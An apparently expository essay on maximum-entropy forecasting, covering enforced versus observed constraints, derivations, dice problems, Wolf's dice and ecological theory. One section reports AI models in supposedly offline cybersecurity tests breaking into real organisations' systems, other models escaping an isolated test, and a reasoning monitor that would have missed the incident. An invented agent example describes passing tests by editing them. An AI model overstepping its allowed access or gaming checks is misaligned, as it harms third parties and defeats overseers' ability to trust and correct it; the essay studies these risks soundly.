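| Item on the list | What enforces it | What could undermine it | Class |
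|---|---|---|---|
| No refund over £50 | Payment software rejects larger payments | Several payments on one order | Enforced for each payment, but not for the order's total |
| Context length of 200,000 words or word pieces | The software that runs the model | Notes that the system saves and reads later | Enforced for each step, but not for a whole task |
| Budget of £2 per case | The billing software stops the system | Permission to open new cases | Enforced for each case, but not for the total |
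| Success in 460 of 500 test cases | Nothing | Harder cases or a new version of the model | Observed regularity |
| Refusal of 9.9% of test requests | Nothing | A different mix of requests | Observed regularity |
| Instruction never to promise a delivery date | Nothing outside the model | Persistent customers or long conversations | Observed regularity |

The list should state each hard limit as the software applies it. The payment software checks one payment at a time, so a forecast that rules out refunds of more than £50 per order will be wrong as soon as the system pays £30 twice on the same order.

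Instructions belong with the measured averages, however strict their wording, because the model may not always follow them. The company can measure how often it does. If the system obeyed the instruction about delivery dates in 990 of 1,000 test conversations, the forecaster should enter a compliance rate of 99% rather than an absolute ban.

The overall refusal rate can change even when the system doesn't. Suppose the system refuses 90% of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones. In a test where a tenth of the requests are fraudulent, it refuses 9.9% overall. If only a hundredth of real requests are fraudulent, it will refuse about 1.9% overall. The forecaster can account for this by entering the two rates as separate constraints and estimating the mix of requests from real traffic.

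Once the list is sorted, the forecaster uses enforced constraints to rule out possibilities, and enters observed regularities as data or as averages with a tolerance. Success in 460 of 500 cases is a rate of 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 94%. That interval accounts for chance in the selection of test cases. If real cases differ from the test cases, the tolerance has to be wider, and the forecaster can't work out how much wider from the sample size.

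A constraint binds if removing it changes the forecast. If the starting weights come from logs in which the system almost never tries to pay more than £20, the £50 limit hardly binds. Running the forecast with and without each constraint shows which ones matter most. Those deserve the most careful checking, as does any constraint that rules out a serious harm, even if the harm would be rare without it.

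### A closed test that was open

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and both Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests believed this.

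A forecaster who listed "no internet access" as an enforced constraint would have given these break-ins a probability of zero. A sentence in the models' instructions can't disconnect a computer, so any enforcement had to come from the partner's network settings. The forecaster could have checked those settings by testing the connection. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

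The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found none of them until July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It did so after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test through an unknown software flaw. In OpenAI's case, the mistake would have been to assume that the models couldn't affect the isolation. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model, but it had deliberately given that model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

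Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six runs, about 1 in 23,500, and four of the six were runs of the same test. As with the agent whose login expires, this overall rate averages over very different conditions. It is too high for a test that really is closed and could be far too low for one with an open connection.

In July, Anthropic thought the false constraint explained most of what had happened, because the models had mistaken real computers for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed part of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

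Correcting the list would therefore have shown that break-ins were possible, but not how often to expect them, which depends on the model. In a simulated recreation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. These rates are observed regularities, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them outside the simulation. It says that building tests that represent a system's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

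### What the stated probability leaves out

A forecaster can also leave out a relevant fact, and nothing in the forecast's probabilities shows the omission. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study the common practice of multiplying the probabilities of two events to estimate the chance that both happen, when the estimator knows nothing about how they are related. A maximum-entropy forecast also treats the events as independent if its only constraints are their separate probabilities and the starting weights don't link them.

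Their example uses prime numbers. Among the whole numbers up to N, about 1 in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes, or about 5,200 below a million. This estimate grows without limit as N does. If the pairs were also independent of one another, there would be infinitely many with probability 1. In fact there is only one pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

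The same method works fairly well for primes that are two apart, such as 11 and 13. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random. Together with similar facts about other divisors, this raises the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 6,900 pairs below a million, compared with a true count of 8,169. Nothing in the original calculation shows that it is roughly right for primes two apart but badly wrong for primes one apart.

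Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate may be wrong. The first is chance. The method predicts about one pair of primes that differ by two between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising. The second, which they call defeasibility, is that someone may later notice a connection that overturns the estimate. The stated probability covers only chance, so the method can assign a probability of 1 to a false statement.

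Noticing one more fact doesn't always improve an estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, consider the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the expected total of the twenty digits is 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, which is further from the true total of 78. They propose that a good estimator should at least be unable to predict its own errors. So a forecaster whose earlier lists have mostly missed ways for a system to cause harm, and seldom missed things that would prevent it, should raise the probability of harm now, before finding the next omission.

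A model and its safeguards may not fail independently, though it is especially tempting to presume that they do. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 5% of bad behaviour. If the failures were independent, 1 task in 2,000 would contain an unnoticed failure. Anthropic found that monitors which read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. The two failures weren't independent, because the same faulty reasoning that accompanied the break-in would have hidden it.

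A forecaster who doubts a constraint can calculate the forecast with and without it and average the two, weighted by how likely the constraint is to hold. This helps only with constraints they think to doubt. Suppose a developer is 98% sure that a test is closed off from outside systems, and expects 5% of runs to reach one if it isn't. The probability for any one run is then 0.1% instead of zero. The expected number over 10,000 runs is 10, but a result near 10 is very unlikely because all the runs share one network configuration. Probably none will reach an outside system, but about 500 will if the test isn't closed off.

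## Calculating the forecast and what it guarantees

Once a forecaster has the possibilities, their starting weights and the constraints, the rest is calculation. Many distributions usually fit the constraints. MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a chapter of course notes, describes a restaurant that sells burgers for $1, chicken for $2 and fish for $3, and whose customers pay $1.75 on average. This average means that burgers make up 25% to 62.5% of orders, chicken at most 75% and fish at most 37.5%. Of the distributions that fit, the one with maximum entropy is 46.6% burgers, 31.8% chicken and 21.6% fish. If the average is right, burgers must be at least a quarter of the orders, but they need not be close to 46.6%.

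### Deriving the exponential form

Each possibility x has a reference weight R(x), and the forecaster knows the average, a, of some quantity f(x), such as the price of a meal. The forecast P is the distribution with the lowest relative entropy to R among those that give f an average of a.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add each condition to the quantity we want to minimise, with an unknown weight called a Lagrange multiplier. With multipliers α and β, this gives

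L = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / R(x)] − α [Σ P(x) − 1] − β [Σ P(x) f(x) − a]

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each probability P(x) is zero:

ln [P(x) / R(x)] + 1 − α − β f(x) = 0

Solving for P(x) gives the exponential form:

P(x) = R(x) e^(βf(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x) e^(βf(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, which determines α. Raising β moves probability towards possibilities with a high f, which raises the average. So only one value of β makes the average equal a, and a computer can find it by trial and error. Relative entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the probabilities, so this solution is the minimum.

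Multiplying each reference weight by an exponential and rescaling is called exponential tilting. Gibbs's formula for a gas has the same form, with equal reference weights, energy in place of f, and a minus sign by convention. If the forecaster knows several averages, each gets its own multiplier and the terms are added in the exponent. Outcomes ruled out by a hard limit get a reference weight of zero.

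### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes set the best-known exercise of this kind in lectures at Brandeis in 1962. Someone throws a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average was 4.5, not the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The forecaster must then give a probability for each face on the next throw. Jaynes made the number of throws very large so that the forecaster could ignore chance variation in the average.

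With equal reference weights and f(x) equal to the number of spots, β is 0.371, so each face is e^0.371, or 1.45, times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. The probabilities for 1 to 6 spots are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The entropy of this distribution is 1.614 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.792 nats for a fair die.

van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, solves the same exercise by Bayesian updating. This method begins with every possible set of six long-run frequencies equally probable, rules out those whose mean isn't 4.5, and averages the rest. The results are 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.262 and 0.342. They are close to Jaynes's, but they come with error bars, and these are nearly as large as the estimates. For a six, the standard deviation is 19.6 percentage points, so it makes little sense to argue over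 whether the right figure is 34.7% or 34.2%.

The error bars matter when forecasting more than one throw. If we knew that the long-run frequency of sixes was 34.2%, the chance of two sixes in a row would be its square, 11.7%. Because the frequency is uncertain, a first six is evidence that this die produces a lot of sixes, which raises the chance of two in a row to 15.5%. Jaynes's six probabilities don't include this uncertainty, and van Enk recounts that Jaynes accepted that they apply only to a single throw.

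### An agent that succeeds four times in five

The same calculation works for an AI agent. In an invented example, a company uses an agent for programming tasks and counts a task as a success if the program passes a set of tests. In logs from the previous version, the agent properly finished 60% of tasks, gave up on 30%, asked a person for help on 9% and used a work-around on 1%. A work-around is a way of scoring well that the rule-makers didn't intend, such as editing the tests so that they pass. The company's automatic count includes work-arounds as successes because, like proper work, they pass the tests.

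The old success rate was therefore 61%. The company measures a success rate of 80% for the new version, but doesn't examine how the agent succeeded. Here f is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so tilting to match the new rate multiplies the probability of each kind of success by 0.80/0.61, or 1.311, and the probability of each kind of failure by 0.20/0.39, or 0.513.

| Outcome | Counts as a success | Reference | Forecast |
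|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes properly | Yes | 0.60 | 0.787 |
| Gives up | No | 0.30 | 0.154 |
| Asks for help | No | 0.09 | 0.046 |
| Uses a work-around | Yes | 0.01 | 0.013 |

The old version finished 60 tasks properly for every work-around, and the forecast keeps that ratio, though nothing the company measured about the new version supports it. The extra successes could all be work-arounds. The agent would then finish 60% of tasks properly and use a work-around on 20%, a ratio of 3 to 1, and its success rate would still be 80%. Minimising relative entropy rules out this distribution only because it is further from the old version's behaviour than the forecast is, at 0.466 nats compared with 0.083.

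Keeping the ratio is reasonable if whatever raised the success rate helped both routes equally. A change that made the agent better at programming might favour proper work, while one that made it better at finding flaws in tests would favour exploiting them. The forecaster can't tell what changed from the success rate alone, and so needs other evidence.

### From forecasts to policies

For an agent that chooses actions to earn a reward, the exponential form becomes a policy:

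P(a) = R(a) e^(β × reward(a)) / Z

Here R is the reference policy in a given situation and a is an action. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is their ratio under R, multiplied by e to the power of β times the difference in their rewards. In the example, β is 0.939, so a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the ratio by 2.56. Proper work and work-arounds both earn one point, so the ratio between them stays at 60 to 1. If work-arounds earned two points and β didn't change, the ratio would fall to about 23 to 1.

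This formula also describes the goal of reinforcement learning with a relative-entropy penalty, in which developers train a model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) D(P‖R)

If P* stands for the tilted policy above, this expression equals

(1/β) [ln Z − D(P‖P*)]

Since ln Z doesn't depend on P, the best policy is P*. Korbak and colleagues proved this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). In Belrose and Pope's terms, the reward is evidence that updates the old policy, so a heavier penalty, which means a smaller β, makes that evidence weaker. *SuperHF* (2023), which instead uses β for the weight of the penalty, notes that without a penalty the model puts all its probability on a single best output.

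This result is a reason to take maximum-entropy forecasts of trained models seriously. If the company had trained the old agent with one point per passed test and a penalty weight of 1.065 (1/0.939), training would have produced exactly the four probabilities in the table, provided that the reward treated proper work and work-arounds alike and training reached its best policy. The penalty may also have less effect than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

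### Causal entropy for a series of decisions

A long task involves many decisions, with chance events between them. Maximising the entropy of the whole history of actions and events would make the forecast favour gambles, even if the agent has no reason to seek them. The earlier agent's first move leads to one outcome and its second leads to nine. If chance picks among the nine with equal probability, the entropy of the whole history is highest when the agent makes the second move 90% of the time, because chance then adds more variety.

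Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to avoid this. Causal entropy adds up only the entropy of the agent's own choices, each measured given the situation the agent is in when it makes that choice:

H = average of Σ [−ln P(action at step t | state at step t)]

In the example, chance no longer counts, so the two moves get 50% each. If the agent can choose among the nine outcomes, that choice does count, and the second move goes back to 90%. Random utilities gave the same two figures.

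To calculate the forecast, the forecaster works backwards from the last step. With equal reference weights, each action gets the weight

w(a) = e^(β × reward(a) + average V of the next state)

where V of a state is the logarithm of the sum of the weights of all the actions available there, and V is zero when the task ends. The probability of an action is its weight divided by that sum. With no rewards, a state with nine possible actions has a V of ln 9, so a move that leads there has nine times the weight of a move that ends the task. If the reference weights differ, each w(a) gets multiplied by R(a).

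Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed causal entropy for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Their method picks the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator on certain averages, such as how often a driver changes lanes. The multipliers then estimate how much the demonstrator cares about each feature. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) describes the method as a way to forecast. Researchers still use it, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations.

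According to Gleave and Toyer, the method treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes. This suits people, who often make them, but is less suitable for an AI agent that departs from the expected behaviour because it has found a better-scoring route that the forecaster's list of features leaves out. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) raises a more basic concern, that Ziebart and colleagues never properly explained why a forecaster should apply the constraints one step at a time. The risk-seeking forecasts show that some such restriction is needed, but not that this is the only suitable one.

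### The worst case for the die

So far the reason for choosing the forecast with the highest entropy has been caution. There is also a mathematical result about how badly that forecast can do, measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave a six a probability of 34.7% loses 1.06 nats if a six comes up, and one who gave it 1% loses 4.61.

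The result concerns a game in which a forecaster announces a distribution for the die, and an opponent then chooses the true distribution, from all those with a mean of 4.5, to maximize the forecaster's expected log loss. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecaster's best choice because it has the smallest worst-case loss. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) trace this minimax theorem to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979 and give a short proof.

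For the die, the proof takes two steps. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the forecast's log loss on a throw of n spots is a straight line:

3.283 − 0.371n

The expected loss therefore depends only on the average of n, so it is 1.614 nats whichever distribution with a mean of 4.5 the opponent chooses. Any other forecast has a worse worst case, because the opponent can make the maximum-entropy distribution the true one. Expected log loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution, so the other forecast's expected loss would then be more than 1.614 nats.

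Van Enk's Bayesian probabilities can do better or worse than maximum entropy, depending on how the die behaves. If it lands on 1 an eighth of the time and on 5 otherwise, their expected loss is 1.52 nats, which is lower than maximum entropy's. If it lands on 4 three-quarters of the time and on 6 otherwise, their expected loss is 1.68 nats, which is higher. Someone with good reasons for the Bayesian prior may be willing to accept that risk. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should use maximum entropy. They warn that preparing for the worst case has its own problems and that the conflict with Bayesian updating remains.

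The guarantee is also limited to the expected loss, so the forecast can still be far off about the chance of a particular outcome. A die that lands on 1 in 30% of throws and on 6 in the other 70% has a mean of 4.5. So does a die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often. With that mean, the chance of a 1 can be anything from 0 to 0.30, while the forecast gives it 0.054. The expected loss is the same for both dice because the first die's frequent sixes, which each bring a small loss, offset the large losses from its ones.

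The forecast also depends on the penalty. Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other kinds of loss, each of which has its own version of entropy. One common alternative adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the result, counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0. For a mean of 4.5, the probabilities in the forecast with the best worst case rise in equal steps from 2.4% for a 1 to 31.0% for a 6. The probability of a 1 is less than half what it was under the original penalty, although the facts about the die are the same.

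### Which predictions the success rate supports

When the reference weights are unequal, as they are for the programming agent, the theorem guarantees an improvement over the reference distribution, not a fixed loss. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, explains this as betting. For the programming agent, a bookmaker would set odds from the old version's record, so that a winning £1 bet returns £1.67 on proper work and £100 on a work-around. Before each task, a bettor would divide all their money among the four outcomes in proportion to the forecast.

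A success of either kind multiplies the bettor's money by 1.311, and a failure of either kind multiplies it by 0.513. If 80% of tasks succeed, the money grows by about 8.7% per task in the long run. The natural logarithm of that growth factor is 0.083 nats, the relative entropy between the forecast and the reference. Because the type of success never affects the payout, the bettor can count on this growth but can't use it to infer how many work-arounds there are.

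The forecaster's log loss could be far higher than expected. It would average 0.68 nats per task if the forecast were accurate, but 3.84 if every success were a work-around and every failure a case of giving up. The reference distribution would do slightly worse in that case, at 3.92, so the guaranteed improvement would still hold.

Grünwald proves that, without further assumptions, a forecaster can rely only on the averages of the constrained quantities and of anything we can get from them by multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. If the company earns £5 per passed test, it will average £4 per task. But if each work-around does £1,000 of damage, the forecast puts the average damage at about £13 per task, while the true figure could be as high as £800.

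| Prediction | Forecast | Range that fits an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average income at £5 per success | £4 | £4 |
| Long-run growth of the bettor's money per task | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Chance that the agent asks for help | 4.6% | 0 to 20% |
| Chance of a work-around | 1.3% | 0 to 80% |
| Average damage at £1,000 per work-around | £13 | £0 to £800 |

Predictions in the last three rows depend on the reference distribution, but they may still be the best guesses available when the reference is good. If the answer changes with the reference and the forecaster has no reason to prefer one, Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy for that prediction.

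*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) develops this into a general theory. A distribution is safe for a prediction if the prediction will turn out, on average, as well as it would if the distribution were true, even if the distribution is wrong. In one example, a forecaster knows only that an outcome has a probability of 90%, and splits the other 10% between two alternatives, giving 9% to one and 1% to the other. The distribution is safe for predicting whether the first outcome happens, but not for predicting which alternative happens otherwise. Likewise, the agent's distribution is safe for predictions that depend only on the 80%, but not for those that depend on the 60-to-1 ratio. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a statement of which conclusions it can safely support. For the agent, that statement would include income from passed tests but not damage from work-arounds.

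Even the 80% success rate is safe to use only for some purposes. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long, and the company hasn't checked whether the agent does equally well on both. This doesn't matter if every task is worth the same. But if a short task earns £1 and a long one £10, using 80% for both gives an expected income of £4.40 per task. The true figure would be £3.50 if the agent succeeds at all the short tasks and 60% of the long ones, or £5.30 if it succeeds at 60% of the short tasks and all the long ones.

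A safe forecast can also become unsafe when people use it to decide which bets to take. Grünwald considers a gambler who estimates unknown averages from noisy samples and bets that an average is positive whenever the estimate suggests it probably is. The gambler's 95% intervals contain the true average 95% of the time. But if all the true averages are negative, the gambler bets only when noise makes the estimate too high, and so loses every bet. A company that deploys an agent only after good test results runs a similar risk.

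### When constraints are added or turn out false

The most direct way to fix an unsafe prediction is to measure the quantity being predicted. Suppose the company inspects a large sample of successful tasks and finds that work-arounds make up 5% of all tasks. Adding this as a constraint changes the forecast to 75% proper work and 5% work-arounds, and leaves the forecast for failures unchanged. The guaranteed improvement over the reference rises from 0.083 to 0.114 nats, and the bettor's money now grows by about 12% per task.

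*A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework* shows that, in general, adding a true average to a maximum-entropy model never raises its expected log loss, and lowers it unless the model already had that average right. This is because a new constraint leaves fewer distributions to choose from, so the distance from the reference to the closest one can't shrink, and that distance is the guaranteed improvement over the reference. A particular estimate can still get worse after a new fact, as in the earlier example with digits of square roots, because the theorem is only about average loss.

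All of this requires the constraints to be true. If the new agent's success rate on real tasks is only 61%, as the old version's was, the bettor loses about 9% per task instead of gaining 8.7%. The bettor loses money if the rate is anywhere below about 71%, and the forecaster would have done better to keep the old version's figures. A false hard limit is worse, because it gives zero probability to something that can happen. If that thing does happen, the log loss is infinite, however good the rest of the forecast was. A forecast that treated the cybersecurity tests as closed to the internet would have failed in this way.

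The guarantee can also fail when the forecaster has true information that only narrows the answer to separate possibilities. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks if an update was installed correctly and 95% if it wasn't, and the forecaster doesn't know which. The entropy rule picks 10%, which has the higher entropy because it is closer to 50%. If the update was installed incorrectly, that forecast has an expected log loss of 2.19 nats per task. A forecast of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 nats in either case.

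The minimax theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires any mixture of two allowed distributions to be allowed too. Grünwald calls the 10% answer a dangerous guess and prefers to minimise the worst-case loss directly, which gives 50%. Averaging the two cases with equal weight gives a similar answer, 52.5%.

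## Testing forecasts on dice and ecological communities

A forecast can miss by chance or because its list of constraints is wrong, and the size of the miss often shows which. The earlier forecast was that the programming agent would use a work-around in about 13 of every 1,000 tasks. If the company inspects 1,000 tasks and finds 18, chance can explain the difference, because a count of this size typically varies by three or four in either direction. If it finds 50, the forecaster's list is probably missing a constraint.

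To judge a whole distribution in the same way, we need to know how far chance alone can move the results. For large samples, we can calculate this with Jaynes's concentration theorem.

### How far chance can move the results

Suppose 1,000 rolls of a die average exactly 4.5. A vast number of sequences have this average, and each has an entropy determined by how often each face appears. The maximum-entropy forecast has the highest possible entropy, 1.614 nats. About 95% of the sequences have an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614, and 99.99% are above 1.602. Most sequences also have face frequencies close to the forecast. For example, the forecast predicts 347 sixes, and about 95% of the sequences contain between 327 and 368.

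The entropy figures follow from a formula that Rau (2008) derives in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*. For a six-sided die with one known average, the share of sequences whose entropy is more than Δ below the maximum after N rolls is about

(1 + NΔ) e^(−NΔ)

This equals 5% when NΔ is 4.74, so Δ is 0.0047 nats for 1,000 rolls and a tenth of that for 10,000.

As with coins, the number of sequences of N rolls with given frequencies grows roughly as e^(NH), where the entropy H is now in nats. *Combinatorial Information Theory* points out that by 1,000 trials, even a small difference in entropy makes the ratio between the numbers of sequences enormous. A difference of 0.1 nats gives about 10⁴³ times as many sequences. Rolls split evenly between 4 and 5 also average 4.5, but in 1,000 rolls, sequences that match the forecast outnumber them by about 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1.

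Some concentration appears even in tiny samples. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, count the 243 ways to put five balls into three boxes. In more than half of them, the boxes hold 2, 2 and 1 balls or 3, 1 and 1. Earlier proofs assumed that a constraint holds exactly, but this is unrealistic when the constraint is an average measured on past data. Oikonomou and Grünwald allow a tolerance and calculate how many trials are enough for the results to concentrate. If the tolerance is too loose for the accuracy the forecaster wants, the results may not concentrate around the forecast at all.

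### What a surprising average implies

Sanov's theorem, named after the mathematician Ivan Sanov, gives the chance that a sample looks unlike its source. If N results come independently from a distribution R, the probability that their frequencies look like some other distribution f is roughly

e^(−N·D(f‖R))

where D is the relative entropy in nats. Among the frequencies that satisfy a constraint, those of the maximum-entropy forecast have the lowest relative entropy to R, so they are exponentially more probable than the others. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* rests its defence of the method as a shortcut on this theorem.

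The theorem also shows how rarely a sample satisfies a surprising constraint. The relative entropy between the forecast for a mean of 4.5 and a fair die is 0.178 nats, so a fair die has a chance of roughly e^(−178), or 10^(−77), of averaging 4.5 over 1,000 rolls. Anyone who saw that average would conclude the die was loaded. But the forecast counts all sequences of rolls equally because a fair die produces them with equal probability, and a loaded die doesn't.

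Van Enk's error bars allow for this. The standard deviation for a six was nearly 20 percentage points. Giving equal weight to every sequence of rolls that averages 4.5 would make it about one point. The larger figure better reflects how little we can learn from one average about a die with an unknown defect. Van Enk also argues that statistical mechanics relies on physical properties that the dice problem lacks, so the method's success with gases gives us little reason to trust it here.

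Grünwald makes a related point in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008). Suppose we learn that the die lands on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half. This is consistent with the average of 4.5 but rules out the vast majority of sequences with that average. Jaynes allowed for such cases. He claimed that the forecast would match experiment only if it included "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment", so a large forecast error is evidence that a constraint was left out.

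The forecaster can measure a miss by multiplying the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the forecast by 2N. If the list is complete, the result should be close to the number of frequencies that are still free to vary. Statisticians more often use chi-squared, which is the sum of the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The two measures nearly agree when the misses are small.

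For the programming agent, only two of the four frequencies are free to vary, because all four must add up to 1 and the forecaster took the success rate from the data. The measure would exceed 6 by chance alone only one time in 20. If the company found 50 work-arounds in 1,000 tasks and the rest of the forecast was right, the measure would be 62.

### Wolf's 20,000 throws

Jaynes tried this kind of test on the records of Wolf, a Swiss astronomer who had thrown a pair of dice 20,000 times. Jaynes analysed the results for one of the dice. The last column below gives the maximum-entropy forecast after he added two constraints.

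| Face | Observed | Fair die | With two added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,852 |

With a fair die, each count would typically be within about 53 of 3,333, but Wolf threw almost 600 too many sixes. Chi-squared is 271, while a fair die would typically give about 5. By Rau's formula, the probability of so large a misfit is around 10^(−56). A Bayesian calculation in *Wolf's Dice* compares a fair die with one that could have any six probabilities, all sets of them being equally likely beforehand. The counts are about 10⁵⁰ times as probable under the second assumption.

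Jaynes then asked what could be physically wrong with the die. Its maker had hollowed out the spots, which removed the most ivory from the face with six. This shifted the centre of gravity away from that face, so high numbers should come up more often. Jaynes represented this by a constraint on the average number of spots, which was 3.598 instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die.

The second defect was in the die's shape. A perfect cube is hard to cut, and Jaynes expected the last dimension cut to differ slightly from the other two. Because threes and fours were both rare, he inferred that the die was longer from the 3 to the 4 than in the other two directions, which makes it less likely to land on either face. He therefore added a constraint on the combined frequency of threes and fours.

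Together, the two constraints reduce chi-squared from 271 to about 9. The shape accounts for roughly three-quarters of the improvement and the centre of gravity for the rest. Jaynes inferred both physical flaws from the forecast's errors, without examining the ivory die.

Whether the remaining 9 is acceptable depends on how many frequencies we treat as free. Jaynes first argued for five, in which case chance would produce a misfit this large about 9% of the time. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1989), he admits that this argument was hasty. The right number is three, because he had fitted two averages to the data, and the probability is then about 2.5%, below the usual threshold of 5%. Rau takes this as a sign that the die may have had a third, very small imperfection. While rechecking the figures, Jaynes also noticed by accident that N times the shortfall in entropy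 was always half of chi-squared, which is the relationship in the concentration theorem.

### Whether added constraints can explain anything

An obvious objection is that no result can count against the method if the forecaster may add a constraint after every miss. Five suitable constraints will exactly reproduce any frequencies from a six-sided die, even if someone swapped the die halfway through the experiment, so the match would not explain the data.

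Rau (2010), in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system*, answers part of this by requiring each constraint to improve the fit enough to justify the flexibility it adds. A model that could fit any result spreads its probability over all of them, so it assigns little to the one that happens. For large samples, the resulting rule of thumb is that constraints are worth adding only if they reduce chi-squared by much more than ln N each, where N is the sample size. For Wolf's die, ln N is about 10. Jaynes's two constraints reduce chi-squared by 131 each, while the three more needed for a perfect fit would reduce it by only 3 each. The rule therefore favours stopping at two, although the remaining misfit is statistically significant.

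The rule compares only the models that someone has proposed. Rau stresses that statistics can't replace thinking up candidates that make physical sense, and that a later proposal may still beat the winner. Jaynes also relied partly on hindsight, because he had a reason to expect one odd dimension but used the results to decide which one. Someone with callipers could have checked his answer, and a second set of throws would have been a fairer test than the ones that suggested the constraints.

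However, the second set of throws would have to use the same method. The probability that a block with unequal sides lands on a given face changes with the height of the fall and the elasticity of the surface. A constraint inferred from one set of throws may therefore depend on the table as much as on the die.

A company faces the same temptation when an AI system surprises it. It can blame a change in the customers, the instructions or the software, and each explanation will fit the logs it was devised to explain. The company learns more if it writes down the proposed constraint, uses it to forecast how the system will behave on new tasks, and then runs those tasks.

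### Harte's theory of ecology

Ecological communities are a harder test than dice because plants and animals compete with one another, and natural selection has shaped them to survive and reproduce. The ecologist John Harte and colleagues developed the maximum entropy theory of ecology (METE) to predict the general structure of a community from a few totals, which ecologists call state variables. *Derivations of the Core Functions of the Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology* (Brummer and Newman, 2019) lists these as the community's area, number of species, number of individuals and total metabolic energy, meaning the rate at which all the individuals together use energy.

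The theory is about a random choice in two steps. Someone picks a species at random from the community and then picks one of its members. R(n, ε) is the probability that the species has n individuals and that the chosen one uses energy at a rate of ε, on a scale where the smallest individual has a rate of 1. If the community has S species, N individuals and a total metabolic rate of E, two averages must hold:

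- the average of n is N/S, the number of individuals per species
- the average of nε is E/S, the energy use per species

The forecast is the R with the highest entropy that satisfies both. Area is needed only for predictions about where organisms live. With a multiplier for each average, the solution has the usual exponential form:

R(n, ε) = e^(−λ₁n − λ₂nε) / Z

To find how abundant species are, we add up R over all values of ε. The factor e^(−λ₂nε) falls n times as fast for a species with n individuals as for a species with one, which makes the total smaller by about a factor of n. The probability that a species has n individuals is then approximately

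e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)n) / (Cn)

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the log-series distribution, which the statistician Ronald Fisher had fitted to collections of insects in 1943. It describes communities with a few common species and many rare ones.

For example, suppose a forest has 100 species and 10,000 trees. According to the log-series, about 15 species have a single tree, and half the species have 14 or fewer. If we had used equal starting weights and constrained only the average number of trees per species, we would have predicted one species with a single tree and half the species with 69 or fewer.

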